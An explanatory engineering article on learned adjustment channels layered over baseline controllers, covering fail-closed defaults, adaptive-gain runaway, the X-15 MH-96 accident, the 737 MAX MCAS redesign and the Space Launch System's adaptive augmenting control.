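# Fail-closed defaults for learned adjustment channels: when to switch them off and what to fall back to

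## What a learned adjustment channel is and what failing closed means

Many automatic systems make decisions in two layers. The lower layer, the baseline, is a fixed rule that engineers wrote and tested in advance, such as the control law that turns a pilot's pedal movement into a rudder angle, or the formula that sets the dose in an insulin pump. The upper layer has learned from data, or keeps learning while the system runs, and it shifts the rule's output up or down. This upper layer is a learned adjustment channel if the system can also run without it.

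Because the baseline can run alone, engineers can switch the channel off. They must then decide when to do so, what makes that decision and what the system does next. A common, cautious approach is to leave the channel off until someone enables it, and to switch it off again when something looks wrong. This has little downside if the baseline works well alone, but switching the channel off can cause damage if the baseline works poorly.

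### Adding and multiplying

A channel can act on the output by addition or by multiplication. With an added correction, the command $u$ that goes to the motor, valve or control surface is

$$u = u_{\text{base}} + u_{\text{learned}}$$

NASA flew a channel of this kind on an F-15 research aircraft, where a neural network added corrections to the baseline's commands. With a multiplying gain, the command is

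$$u = k \times u_{\text{base}}$$

and the channel supplies $k$, as the adaptive part of the autopilot does on NASA's Space Launch System rocket.

Roboticists use the term residual learning when the learned adjustment is added to the baseline's output. In *Residual Policy Learning* (2018), Silver, Allen and colleagues tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks. In one, a hand-designed baseline pushes a block to a target on a table. When the researchers cut the block's friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.18, the same pushes sent it off the edge. After a million simulator steps, a neural network that learned corrections to the baseline was doing the task, while a robot trained for as long without a baseline never touched the block. Training adjusts only the network's parameters, and the baseline does not depend on them, so the method works with any baseline, however crude. Training also leaves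 the baseline unchanged, so removing the correction restores the controller that was already tested.

The same structure appears in *Residual MPC* (2025), which adds a learned correction to a robot's walking controller, and in *Model Based Residual Policy Learning with Applications to Antenna Control* (2022). The residual method in *REFINEPPO* (2026) does not qualify, because a single learned policy repeatedly corrects its own proposed action before acting. There is no separate controller underneath, so switching off the learned part would leave nothing to run.

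Each form has a neutral value, the channel output that leaves the baseline's command unchanged. It is 0 for an added correction and 1 for a gain. Suppose the baseline commands 4 degrees of elevator, the hinged surface on an aircraft's tail that pitches the nose up or down. An added correction of 0.5 makes that 4.5 degrees, and a correction of 0 leaves it at 4. A gain of 1.2 makes it 4.8 degrees, and a gain of 1 leaves it at 4. But a gain of 0 makes it 0 degrees whatever the pilot or autopilot commands, even though the baseline is still computing.

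This is an easy mistake to make in software. Many programs put zero in a variable that nobody has set, or in place of a message that never arrived, and to an engineer used to added corrections zero looks like the careful choice. One way round it is to let a switch $s$, equal to 1 when the channel is on and 0 when it is off, act on the departure from neutral:

$$u = u_{\text{base}} + s\,u_{\text{learned}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad u = \bigl[1 + s\,(k-1)\bigr]\,u_{\text{base}}$$

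With $s = 0$ both expressions reduce to $u_{\text{base}}$. Writing $s \times k \times u_{\text{base}}$ would bring the fault straight back.

### Off before any evidence

A channel is off by default if $s$ starts at 0 and stays there until someone or something explicitly enables it. Silver and colleagues used a similar default in residual learning. They wanted a method that would never make a good baseline worse, so they set the last layer of the network to zero, which makes the correction zero in every situation when training begins. They also trained a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each action was. Because a poor critic can spoil a good policy, they held the correction fixed until the critic's error fell below a set threshold.

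*Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) used a similar method on a fixed schedule, holding the correction at zero for the first million time steps. The network then produced small random corrections that averaged zero, which kept the arm close to its baseline early in training. Such corrections still disturb the arm, so an engineer who needs the baseline's exact behaviour has to disconnect the channel.

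None of this deals with a fault. Training changes the correction to increase the reward, and starting the last layer at zero provides no way to return the correction to zero afterward.

### What a lock does when the power fails

Engineers use several terms beginning with "fail" to describe how a system responds to a fault, and different trades use them differently. A powered door lock has to keep intruders out but also let people escape from a fire, and these aims can conflict when the power fails. As Greene explains in *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, a fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so a power cut unlocks it, while a fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked. Both terms describe only the outside of the door, and with most products people inside can walk out either way.

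In US workplaces, OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* requires that employees can open an exit door from the inside at all times without a key, and forbids any device on the door that could hinder escape if the device fails. An electromagnetic lock holds the door shut against people on both sides. Where a switch in the door handle or push bar releases the magnet, the 2024 model building codes also require the door to unlock for people leaving when the power fails, according to iDigHardware's *decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026). Even security locks that delay anyone leaving by 15 or 30 seconds must release immediately on a fire alarm or power failure (iDigHardware, 2023).

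From the outside, however, a door should often stay locked when the power fails. Greene questions whether a building should be open to anyone during a power cut, and points out that electric strikes (the powered plates that hold a door's latch) must be fail-secure on fire-rated doors. So the same door may need to open from the inside but stay locked from the outside when the power is cut.

Fail-closed and fail-open name a direction. A fail-closed channel loses its influence on a fault, a missing signal or an unresolved doubt, and a preset fallback takes over. A fail-open channel carries on. (Electricians use the words the other way round: a closed switch lets the current through.)

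A fail-safe system can fail open or closed, as long as the result is safe. NASA (2018) defines fail-safe as a design in which the system reacts to a failure by moving to, or staying in, a safe operating mode, which may include shutting down. A lock that stays shut when it fails is fail-closed. It is probably also fail-safe if it keeps out people from the street, but it may kill people if it traps them in a burning stairwell.

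Fail-operational is more demanding, because the function has to continue after the failure. Kitplanes' *FOFUS* describes a pilot navigating through cloud with two radio receivers. If one fails, the pilot can still follow the route but has to adjust the dials more. If the other fails too, the aircraft can barely navigate on its own, but air traffic controllers can see it on radar and direct the pilot by voice. The arrangement is fail-operational for the first failure and fail-safe for the second. Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition*, in regulatory-style wording, similarly requires an automatic landing system to be able to complete the approach and touchdown after a failure close to the ground.

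### Permission, and where mistakes lead

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in computers. One was fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should grant access only with explicit permission and refuse everything else. The lock trade calls this fail-secure. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency.

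The argument for the principle is that mistakes are easier to notice when the default is refusal. If a program admits only the people on a list, an error will tend to shut out someone who has a right to enter, and that person will complain. If it admits everyone except the people on a list, an error will tend to let in someone it shouldn't, and in normal use nobody may notice. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the designers of any large system will fail to think through some of its parts, and that refusal is the safer default for those parts.

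Machinery has an equivalent, which the software quality reference site arc42 calls de-energize-to-safe. A valve closes or a brake engages when it loses the signal that was holding it open or released, without needing a command.

The argument applies only partly to learned channels. In Saltzer and Schroeder's case, a user who cannot get in complains, which exposes the fault. A machine that has dropped back to its baseline may run well enough that nobody notices, and a channel could stay closed for months while its owners credit it with the results. arc42 pairs the move to a safe state with an alert, and a learned channel needs that alert to replace the user's complaint.

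Their principle covers both the starting state and the response to an error, which may be why people confuse the two, but they are separate choices. For example, a channel is off by default and fail-open if an operator must enable it each morning but it keeps running after its monitor crashes. A channel that starts when the power comes on and shuts off at the first bad sensor reading is on by default and fail-closed.

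### Closing the channel and closing the system

People use "failing closed" to mean either closing the channel or closing the whole system when something goes wrong. Closing the channel sets $s$ to 0, which removes only the channel's influence, so $u = u_{\text{base}}$ and the baseline carries on. Closing the system stops the whole service, as when a motor halts or a server refuses every request. In its list of responses to a bad input, arc42 includes both disabling features and halting motion.

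Some machines can stop completely without harm. A lift whose cable breaks can grip its rails and hang there until help comes, but an aircraft in flight has no comparable safe state. Even in computer security, refusing access can do harm, and Saltzer and Schroeder counted unauthorized denial of use, including a deliberate crash, among the violations that a secure system should prevent. A default gain of 0 causes the same problem, because it shuts down the whole system when the engineer meant to switch off only the adjustment channel.

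Closing only the channel keeps the system running, but with poorer performance, and the loss is larger the more the channel contributes. It also depends on a baseline that can do the job in the conditions at hand. In the hardest of the robot tasks that Silver and colleagues built, the arm had to use a hook to drag objects of unknown shape across a table with hidden bumps. The hand-designed baseline, which managed the simple version perfectly, failed more often than it succeeded. The learned correction was there because the baseline wasn't good enough, so switching it off mid-task would hand the arm back to a controller that usually fails.

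### Frozen and still learning

Some channels stop learning before they go into service, and others go on learning in use. A frozen channel still gives different outputs in different situations, but the rule that produces them no longer changes. FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US aviation regulator first released in August 2024 by the timeline in an FAA (2024) briefing, builds one of its principles on this difference. It calls the frozen kind "learned AI" and the other kind "learning AI". (The agency avoids "offline" and "online" in case readers think of the internet.)

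A developer can put a frozen channel through safety checks before anyone relies on it. The developer may keep collecting data in service to train a better version, but each new version has to pass the checks again. Frequent updates are an awkward middle case, because the data help expose faults quickly but the checks limit how often a new version can be released. Nobody can check every version of a channel that learns in operation, because it changes as it runs. The FAA concludes that the checks must then cover the learning process itself, and treats such systems as a subject for research. It is concerned that a system may adapt in a way that makes it worse and less safe than when it started.

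Whether a channel is frozen or still learning affects how it can fail. When a frozen channel misbehaves, the likely causes are a broken part, a bad input or conditions outside its training. Such conditions don't always make it fail. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* reports that corrections trained in simulation improved a real robot's performance, even though the robot differed a good deal from the simulation and the baseline had changed in the meantime. The result surprised the team. A channel that learns in operation can also fail when every part works and every input is correct, because it can learn the wrong thing. Switching it off therefore takes two decisions, one about its output and one about its learning. If the output is disconnected while the learning continues, the channel receives errors that its corrections can no longer reduce,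 and it may build up a large correction that takes effect as soon as someone reconnects it.

### The parts in order

A complete design puts several parts between the learned component and the machine. The channel produces a correction or a gain. A limiter bounds the size or rate of change of that output, which limits how far even a badly wrong channel can move the system. A monitor checks the channel, or the behaviour of the whole system, for signs of trouble. When the monitor's reading crosses a set threshold, the monitor trips and sets $s$ to 0. The system then switches to the fallback, which may be the plain baseline, a different controller or a controlled stop. The designer also decides whether the channel may return to service by itself once the readings look normal, or must stay off until a person resets it.

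## How an adjustment channel can destabilise a sound system

A baseline that passed every test on its own can still lose control once a channel starts adjusting it, even if no part is broken. This is the main reason to start with the channel off. The argument has three premises: the channel can affect the output that matters, nobody can fully test its behaviour in advance, and its errors change the data it later learns from. If all three hold, the channel should have no influence until there is evidence that it helps, but each premise holds for only some channels.

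### How far the premises hold

The channel's reach matters most when it sets a gain. Think of someone adjusting a shower whose water takes a few seconds to respond. If they turn the tap a little whenever the water feels cold, the temperature settles. If they turn it a long way, they get scalding water, then freezing, then scalding again. The tap works, but the response is too strong for the delay. A wrong gain can do this to a controller. A constant error in an added correction is often easier to live with, because the baseline can push back against it, as the bather would with a tap that ran slightly hot. (An added correction that grows with the error acts like a change of gain and brings the same danger.)

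A small authority limit weakens this premise, unless another part of the system undoes the limit. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the servos in the rocket plane's adaptive controller could move the tail surfaces only 15 degrees either side of a trim position. But a second loop moved the trim position to follow the servos, which gave the controller the surfaces' full travel.

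Testing every combination of inputs quickly becomes impractical. A frozen channel with ten inputs, each tried at ten levels, has ten billion combinations, which would take almost four months to test at a thousand a second. If the channel learns in use, its behaviour also depends on its history. But ordinary software with many inputs has the same problem, and a simple adaptive rule may be easier to analyse than a large fixed one. For the Space Launch System, engineers chose an adaptive gain simple enough to relate directly to the standard measures of how close a control loop is to instability (NASA, 2015). So whether the premise holds depends on how much a designer can show about a particular channel, and not only on whether it learns.

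Errors feed back into learning only in channels that learn in operation, because these channels produce part of their own training data. If such a channel's correction makes the machine shake, the shaking enters the data, and the learning rule determines whether the next correction is gentler or stronger.

### A gain that can only grow

One line of mathematics is enough to produce a rule that always makes it stronger. Let $x$ be a machine's deviation from its target, say in degrees off course, and let the controller push it back with strength $k$. A disturbance $d$, such as a steady crosswind, pushes it away:

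$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -kx + d$$

The designer doesn't know how strong the push needs to be, so the gain adapts:

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma x^2$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. The gain rises while there is a deviation and stops rising when the deviation has gone, which seems sensible.

Without a disturbance, the adjustment works. If $k$ is the gain and $x$ the deviation, $k^2 + \gamma x^2$ stays constant, because its rate of change is $2k\gamma x^2 - 2\gamma k x^2 = 0$. As $x$ shrinks to zero, $k$ levels off at $\sqrt{k_0^2 + \gamma x_0^2}$, where $k_0$ and $x_0$ are the starting values. With $\gamma = 1$, $k_0 = 2$ and $x_0 = 3$, the gain levels off at about 3.6.

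A steady disturbance removes that stopping point. The deviation now settles near $d/k$, which is small when the gain is large but never zero. Putting this into the learning rule gives

$$\frac{dk}{dt} \approx \frac{\gamma d^2}{k^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k^3 \approx k_0^3 + 3\gamma d^2 t$$

The gain grows ever more slowly, but without limit. Random buffeting that averages zero has a similar effect, because the rule squares the deviation, so a push in either direction raises the gain.

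In these equations a huge gain does no harm. A real machine has delays, because sensors, computers and motors all take time. If the controller acts on a reading that is $T$ seconds old, then without the disturbance

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-T)$$

At the stability limit, a disturbance oscillates without growing or dying away, as in $x = \cos\omega t$. Substituting this makes the left side $-\omega\sin\omega t$ and the right side $-k\cos(\omega t - \omega T)$. The two sides match when $\omega T = \pi/2$ and $\omega = k$, so the limit is $kT = \pi/2$. Disturbances die out when $kT$ is below $\pi/2$ and grow when it is above. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the limiting gain is about 15.7, and at that gain the machine swings back and forth once every 0.4 seconds.

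Suppose that $\gamma$ and $d$ are both 1 and the gain starts at 2. The gain reaches the limit of 15.7 after about 1,290 seconds, or 21 minutes. Meanwhile the deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.064, so anyone who watched only the deviation would see the controller improving until it fails. The controller would pass a ten-minute test. Halving the disturbance would delay the failure until nearly an hour and a half after the start, but not prevent it. Once the gain is over the limit, the growing oscillation makes $x^2$ larger, and the gain climbs faster.

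Designers have since added leakage (a steady decay of the gain), dead zones that ignore small errors, and hard bounds on the gain. They had good reason to, because the stability proofs that theorists had produced for several adaptive controllers by 1980 held only if the designer's model had the right form. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues tested such controllers on a simulated system with unmodelled dynamics, meaning real behaviour that the designer's equations leave out. The controller was designed for a simple, gradual response, but the simulated system also had a second, much faster response of a kind that engineers routinely ignore.

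This system is stable with a fixed feedback gain of up to about 17. The adaptive controllers pushed their gain out of the stable range when the command contained a fast oscillation, at about 2.6 cycles a second. The gain could also drift out of that range under a constant command if a small disturbance persisted. The proofs were correct, but they assumed there were no delays or disturbances, and every physical machine has both.

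### The X-15 and the MH-96

NASA and the US Air Force built the X-15 to study flight at up to six times the speed of sound. On its highest flights, above 350,000 feet, the tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, and on the way down their effect increased rapidly. One of the three aircraft, X-15-3, carried the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that moved the surfaces in proportion to the difference between the rotation rate the pilot commanded and the actual rate. The MH-96 adjusted this proportion, called the gain, during flight. The other two aircraft had fixed gains that the pilot could select.

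The MH-96 raised this gain until the loop driving the servos was about to oscillate. A circuit called the gain changer measured the slight tremble at that loop's natural frequency and lowered the gain when the tremble exceeded a preset size. This gave the strongest response the aircraft could take at each moment, without measuring the air around it.

But Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the measurement could be wrong in either direction. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contain some of the same frequency, and they drove the gain too low. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide the tremble, and then the gain climbed past the point of instability. NASA's 1971 report describes two earlier flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, with the pitch gain at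 its maximum on at least one of them.

On 15 November 1967 both errors occurred on one flight. Major Michael Adams launched at 10:30:07 for a planned climb to about 250,000 feet. According to the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc one minute later. The resulting electrical noise lasted almost three minutes and repeatedly pushed the gains down.

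Lower in the atmosphere this would have mattered little, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. Above the atmosphere, the X-15 steered with small rockets. To save their fuel, the system switched them on when the average gain rose above 90 percent and off when it fell below 60 percent. The noise kept the gain low, so the rockets stayed off for most of the unpowered part of the flight, and nothing in the cockpit showed this. The pilot lost his normal steering because the gain was too low, even though that seems the cautious direction for an error.

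By then the aircraft was drifting to the right. At 10:33:05 Adams switched to a separate left-hand stick that worked the rockets directly. His main attitude instrument was in a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and he seems to have misread it and turned further off heading. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. During the spin a failure detector disconnected the gyroscope signal that damped the yaw, because the yaw rate had passed 20 degrees a second. This was a false trip, since the detector was meant to catch a broken gyroscope and the gyroscope was working. The pilot had no indication of the disconnection either.

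Adams came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, in an upside-down dive. His large commands and the rapid rotation had hidden the tremble, and the gains had climbed to their maximum. They did not drop as they should have when the air thickened, and at 10:34:37 the pitch loop became unstable and the tail surfaces began swinging back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees a second. The same surfaces controlled roll, so he lost roll control as well. The aircraft began to break up seventeen seconds later, and Adams was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

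### Would a modern controller have coped?

Thompson and Welsh put only part of the blame on the adaptive gain. Faster servos, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this particular instability. But they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such compromises.

Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined whether better theory would have saved the aircraft. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, they simulated the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading and went into a dive. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that adds an adaptive correction to the output of a baseline controller, whose gains differ between flight conditions.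 The design also estimates how much of the error comes from surfaces reaching the end of their travel, and learns only from the rest. With this design, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same failure and completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that with such a controller all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely.

That is a lot to conclude from one simulated failure, which probably wasn't the one Adams had. In the simulation, a tail surface lost most of its effect, but the 1967 noise disturbed the gain changer and, through it, the steering rockets. The simulation also used an automatic controller in place of the pilot, so it couldn't include a pilot misreading an instrument. And the paper's treatment of saturation covers how far a surface can move, whereas the surfaces that destroyed X-15-3 had reached the limit of how fast they could move. *Adaptive Control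 and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), their later article, is more cautious and describes how events "might have led" to the crash.

NASA's later reviews put more weight on what happened before the final oscillation. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) examines failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments, and their effect on the pilot's decisions. The probe had flown before at lower altitudes without trouble, but nobody had tested its motor for thin air, where its high voltage could arc. Ground controllers had evidence of trouble from the first minute but kept telling Adams he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues judge that he would very likely have survived if the controllers had aborted the mission.

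This is a better account of how the aircraft got into trouble, but Barshi and colleagues also attribute its destruction to loads from the oscillation that the MH-96 controller produced. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed to the left-hand stick and apparently forgot. They conclude that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. On the controller's first flight, in 1961, a yaw oscillation had already been stopped when the yaw channel switched to fixed gain.

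A modern adaptive law might well have prevented the last failure in the chain, but it would not have fixed the earlier problems, which were an untested motor, an instrument whose mode was not labelled, and a pilot who had not been told that his steering rockets were off.

### MCAS, which learned nothing

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX made automatic adjustments on top of ordinary manual control. Engineers wrote its rule in advance and the rule never changed in flight, so the two crashes it caused involved no learning.

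The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. These engines make the control column feel lighter near a stall or in a hard turn than US rules allow. The MCAS software corrects this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It acts only in manual flight with the flaps up, when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) passes a threshold.

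The original version took that angle from a single sensor. According to the FAA's (2020) review of the aircraft, when the reading was high, MCAS moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of its current position. A pilot could counter the movement with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The movements could add up until the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator alone. As with the gain that can only grow, a small fixed step became dangerous because a persistent false signal kept triggering it.

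On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A replacement sensor on the aircraft had a calibration error from an earlier repair. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had the same problem, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed at their destination. The FAA took that landing as evidence that an average crew could handle the fault, and ordered airlines to use a revised procedure. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people.

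So MCAS had an off switch, and one crew had used it successfully. The crews of the two flights that crashed faced several confusing warnings at once, and could not manage the stabiliser as well. The FAA then required a design in which safe flight would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. The changes were:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two sensors, with a comparison between them |
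| Disagreement | Not checked | No activation if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Again five seconds after each reset | Once per high-angle event |
| Movement | Set steps that could add up | At most 2.5 degrees in total per event |
| Overall limit | None on the stabiliser's final position | Disabled if the stabiliser passes a reference position |

The redesigned system moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full 2.5-degree command takes about nine seconds. If the pilot uses the trim switch, MCAS pauses and can then apply only the rest of the original command. It cannot act again until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold. The overall limit leaves the pilot enough elevator movement to control the aircraft with the column alone.

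Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that if the sensors disagree, the whole speed trim system, which includes MCAS, switches off. The shutoff is a latch, since the system stays off for the rest of the flight, according to Aviation Today (2020). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the new flight control software.

Leeham News calls these functions good to have but not necessary for flying the aircraft. The FAA says the MAX would not meet its rules without MCAS, and that Boeing cannot remove it without a comparable replacement. Both can be right, because the rules concern how the control column feels in conditions airliners rarely enter, and tests found the aircraft's basic stall behaviour acceptable with or without the system. Losing MCAS for the rest of one flight therefore matters much less than selling an aircraft that never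 had it. Regulators have examined few systems this closely with their learned channel switched off.

### An emergency with the channel off

The conclusion needs a fourth premise, that the baseline is safe enough on its own. If it isn't, a channel left off cannot help in the emergency it was built for.

The X-15 partly supports this objection. In simulator tests, the MH-96 kept the aircraft acceptable to fly after engineers had changed its aerodynamics so much that a pilot could not control it unaided. Pilots preferred the MH-96 above the atmosphere and during re-entry, where it damped out swings earlier than the fixed-gain system. Elsewhere they rated the two about equally. Thompson and Welsh pointed out that fixed gains had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6, and doubted that the ordinary aircraft then receiving adaptive controllers needed them. These results favour enabling a channel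 only in conditions where it has shown a benefit, although the X-15's electrical fault did its damage in the conditions where the MH-96 was most useful.

Rockets make a stronger case for keeping an adjustment channel on. Engineers don't know exactly how the Space Launch System and the air around it will behave; if they did, a fixed-gain autopilot would be enough. The adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA cites a review of launch vehicle data from 1990 to 2002, which found that better guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated over 40 percent of failures that began with some other malfunction. That finding is tentative and covers much more than adaptive gains, but when a rocket is veering off course, there is little time to diagnose the problem and enable a channel.

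The disagreement is about which of two probabilities is larger. Let $q$ be the chance, per flight, of an emergency that the vehicle would survive with the channel on but not on the baseline. Let $p$ be the chance, per flight, that the channel destroys a vehicle that would have survived on the baseline. Leaving the channel on reduces losses if $q$ is greater than $p$. Both are usually small and hard to measure. X-15-3 had completed 64 flights with the MH-96 before the accident. At the 95 percent confidence level, that record rules out only loss rates above about 4.6 percent per flight.

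Starting with the channel off amounts to assuming that $p$ is larger until someone shows otherwise. Engineers can gather evidence to overturn that assumption without risking the real vehicle. In 2013 NASA ran the rocket's control software on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 trajectories imitating normal and extreme launches.

Another option is to leave the channel off and let an automatic switch enable it when the errors become large. The switch then has to distinguish a real emergency from a faulty sensor. The original MCAS could not do this, because it came on whenever one sensor gave a high reading.

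## Limiting how much the channel can change

A limit on the channel reduces the damage a wrong adjustment can do before a person or a monitor notices the fault and switches the channel off. Some limits apply to the channel's output and others to its learning. Both kinds also restrict correct adjustments, which may arrive late or be too small.

### Restraining the gain that could only grow

The rule $dk/dt = \gamma x^2$, in which any deviation $x$ raises the gain $k$, illustrates what each kind of limit can do. With $\gamma = 1$, a starting gain of 2 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the machine becomes unstable above a gain of 15.7. The table shows the effect of adding one limit at a time, for a steady push of $d = 1$ and for one ten times as strong.

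| Limit | Push of 1 | Push of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passes 15.7 after 21 minutes | Passes 15.7 in under 15 seconds |
| Gain capped at 10 | Stops at 10 | Stops at 10 |
| Gain rises by at most 0.1 a second | Passes 15.7 after 21 minutes | Passes 15.7 after 137 seconds |
| No learning from deviations below 0.1 | Stops at 10 | Passes 15.7 in under 15 seconds |
| Leakage of 1 percent a second toward 2 | Settles at 5.4 | Passes 15.7 in under 20 seconds |

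Only the cap works against both pushes. However, it keeps the deviation from falling below $d/10$, so the stronger push holds the machine one degree off course. The designer also has to know the gain at which the machine becomes unstable. If the real delay were 0.2 seconds, that gain would be about 7.9, and a cap of 10 would be too high to help.

A rate limit does almost nothing against slow drift. As the gain nears 15.7 under the weaker push, it is rising by only 0.004 a second. Under the stronger push, the limit delays the failure by about two minutes, which may be long enough for a monitor to act. NASA's F-15 combined the limit and the monitor in a part called the floating limiter. But the limit also slows the response to a real emergency, when raising the gain from 2 to 4 takes 20 seconds.

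A dead zone stops learning while the deviation is small, because small deviations are often noise. In this example, learning stops once $d/k$ falls to 0.1, which happens at a gain of 10 under the weaker push and 100 under the stronger one. So the designer needs a good idea of how large ordinary disturbances are, and has to accept that the channel will learn nothing from errors smaller than the dead zone.

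Leakage constantly pulls the gain back toward a chosen value. The gain settles where learning and leakage balance, at $k^2(k-2) = 100d^2$, which gives 5.4 for the weaker push and about 22 for the stronger. The weaker push then leaves a permanent deviation of 0.19. Leakage also discards useful learning. If the machine needs a gain of 8, the gain falls back as soon as the errors that raised it become small.

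Most learned channels have many parameters, and a cap on their combined output doesn't stop the parameters themselves from growing. Suppose an engineer caps the gain that reaches the machine at 10 but doesn't cap the stored gain. Under the weaker push the deviation stays at 0.1, so the stored gain keeps rising by 0.01 a second and reaches 46 an hour after it passes 10. If the engineer then adds a way to lower the gain, the stored gain will have to fall by 36 before the machine's behaviour changes.

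Parameter projection prevents this by keeping the parameters themselves inside a chosen set. Suppose the set contains every pair of weights for which $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$ is at most 5. If an update produces (6, 8), which has length 10, the program scales the pair back to (3, 4). The channel can never learn a correction that needs weights outside the set, so the designer has to know roughly how large the correct weights could be.

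### The gain on the Space Launch System

The baseline on NASA's Space Launch System steers the rocket by swivelling its engines, with gains that engineers calculated in advance for each part of the ascent. The adaptive part multiplies the main part of the baseline's command by a further gain, $k$. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe the version that flew on Artemis I, the rocket's first flight. Without its hard limits, and with a simpler smoothing filter, it follows this law:

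$$\frac{1}{c}\frac{dk}{dt} = K_e y_e - K_s y_s - (k-1)$$

Here $K_e$ and $K_s$ are fixed constants, and $c$ sets the speed of adjustment.

The first term raises the gain. The flight computer calculates how the rocket should turn in response to its guidance commands, and $y_e$ reflects the difference between this calculated motion and the actual motion. A large difference usually means that the rocket is responding sluggishly, so the controller corrects more strongly. A filter removes any constant part of the error, which could otherwise hold the gain at its upper limit.

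The second term lowers the gain when the steering command contains fast oscillations. These can come from the rocket bending, propellant sloshing in the tanks, or steering actuators reaching their top speed. The computer filters out the slow part of the command, squares the rest so that swings in both directions count, and smooths the result to give $y_s$.

Engineers call this part the spectral damper and took the idea from the X-15 and the X-20, a cancelled spaceplane. The rocket's gain, unlike the X-15's, stays near 1 unless something disturbs it. In their 2012 account of the original design, *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, Orr and VanZwieten add that digital filters are immune to the electrical saturation that hid the tremble on X-15-3.

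The last term is leakage, and it pulls the gain toward 1, the neutral value. If both signals are zero, the solution is

$$k(t) = 1 + \bigl[k(0) - 1\bigr]e^{-ct}$$

A gain of 1.6 therefore falls to about 1.22 after one time constant, $1/c$, and to 1.03 after three. Orr and VanZwieten's simulations used a leakage time constant of 20 seconds.

With leakage, steady signals produce a steady gain, $1 + K_e y_e - K_s y_s$, whereas under the runaway rule a steady error raised the gain forever. If the error term contributes 0.4, the gain settles at 1.4. If an oscillation then adds 0.3 to the damper term, the gain falls to 1.1.

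Letting the gain leak back to 1 has a drawback when the baseline alone can't keep the rocket stable. Some error has to persist, or the gain would return to 1 and the rocket would become unstable again. *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017) describes a simulation with the baseline weakened until the rocket became unstable. The adaptive gain rose and stayed up, and the rocket kept swaying slightly but didn't lose control.

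### A factor of two in each direction

The gain margin of a control loop is the factor by which its gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers measure it in decibels, where 6 dB is a factor of two. A rocket needs a margin in both directions. Too high a gain can shake the structure, but many rockets are aerodynamically unstable and will topple if the corrections are too weak.

Designers normally require the baseline to remain stable if its gain is doubled or halved. In the early design cycles, NASA allocated this whole range to the adaptive part, limiting its gain to between 0.5 and 2.0. If the adaptive gain stuck at either limit, a rocket that matched its model should still be stable, but only just, with no margin left for an error in the model. In Orr and VanZwieten's example of a typical rocket 30 seconds after liftoff, doubling the gain brought the rocket to the edge of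 instability, with an oscillation at 0.57 cycles a second that neither grew nor died away.

A loop that is stable at every fixed gain within the limits can still become unstable if the gain keeps changing. VanZwieten and colleagues therefore used a stricter method, based on the circle criterion, to calculate how much a varying gain could change before it destabilised the rocket. They treat the limits as a fail-safe and advise considering tighter ones if the limits ever exceed the calculated margin.

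In the 2012 version, the gain rose more slowly as it approached its upper limit. The rule squared the error, as the runaway rule does, but multiplied the result by a factor that shrank from two-thirds at a gain of 1 to a tenth at 1.85 and zero at 2. The Artemis I software instead clips the target value of the gain and then smooths it. The smoothing also limits how fast the gain can change, to at most $1.5c$ in the simplified law with the early limits.

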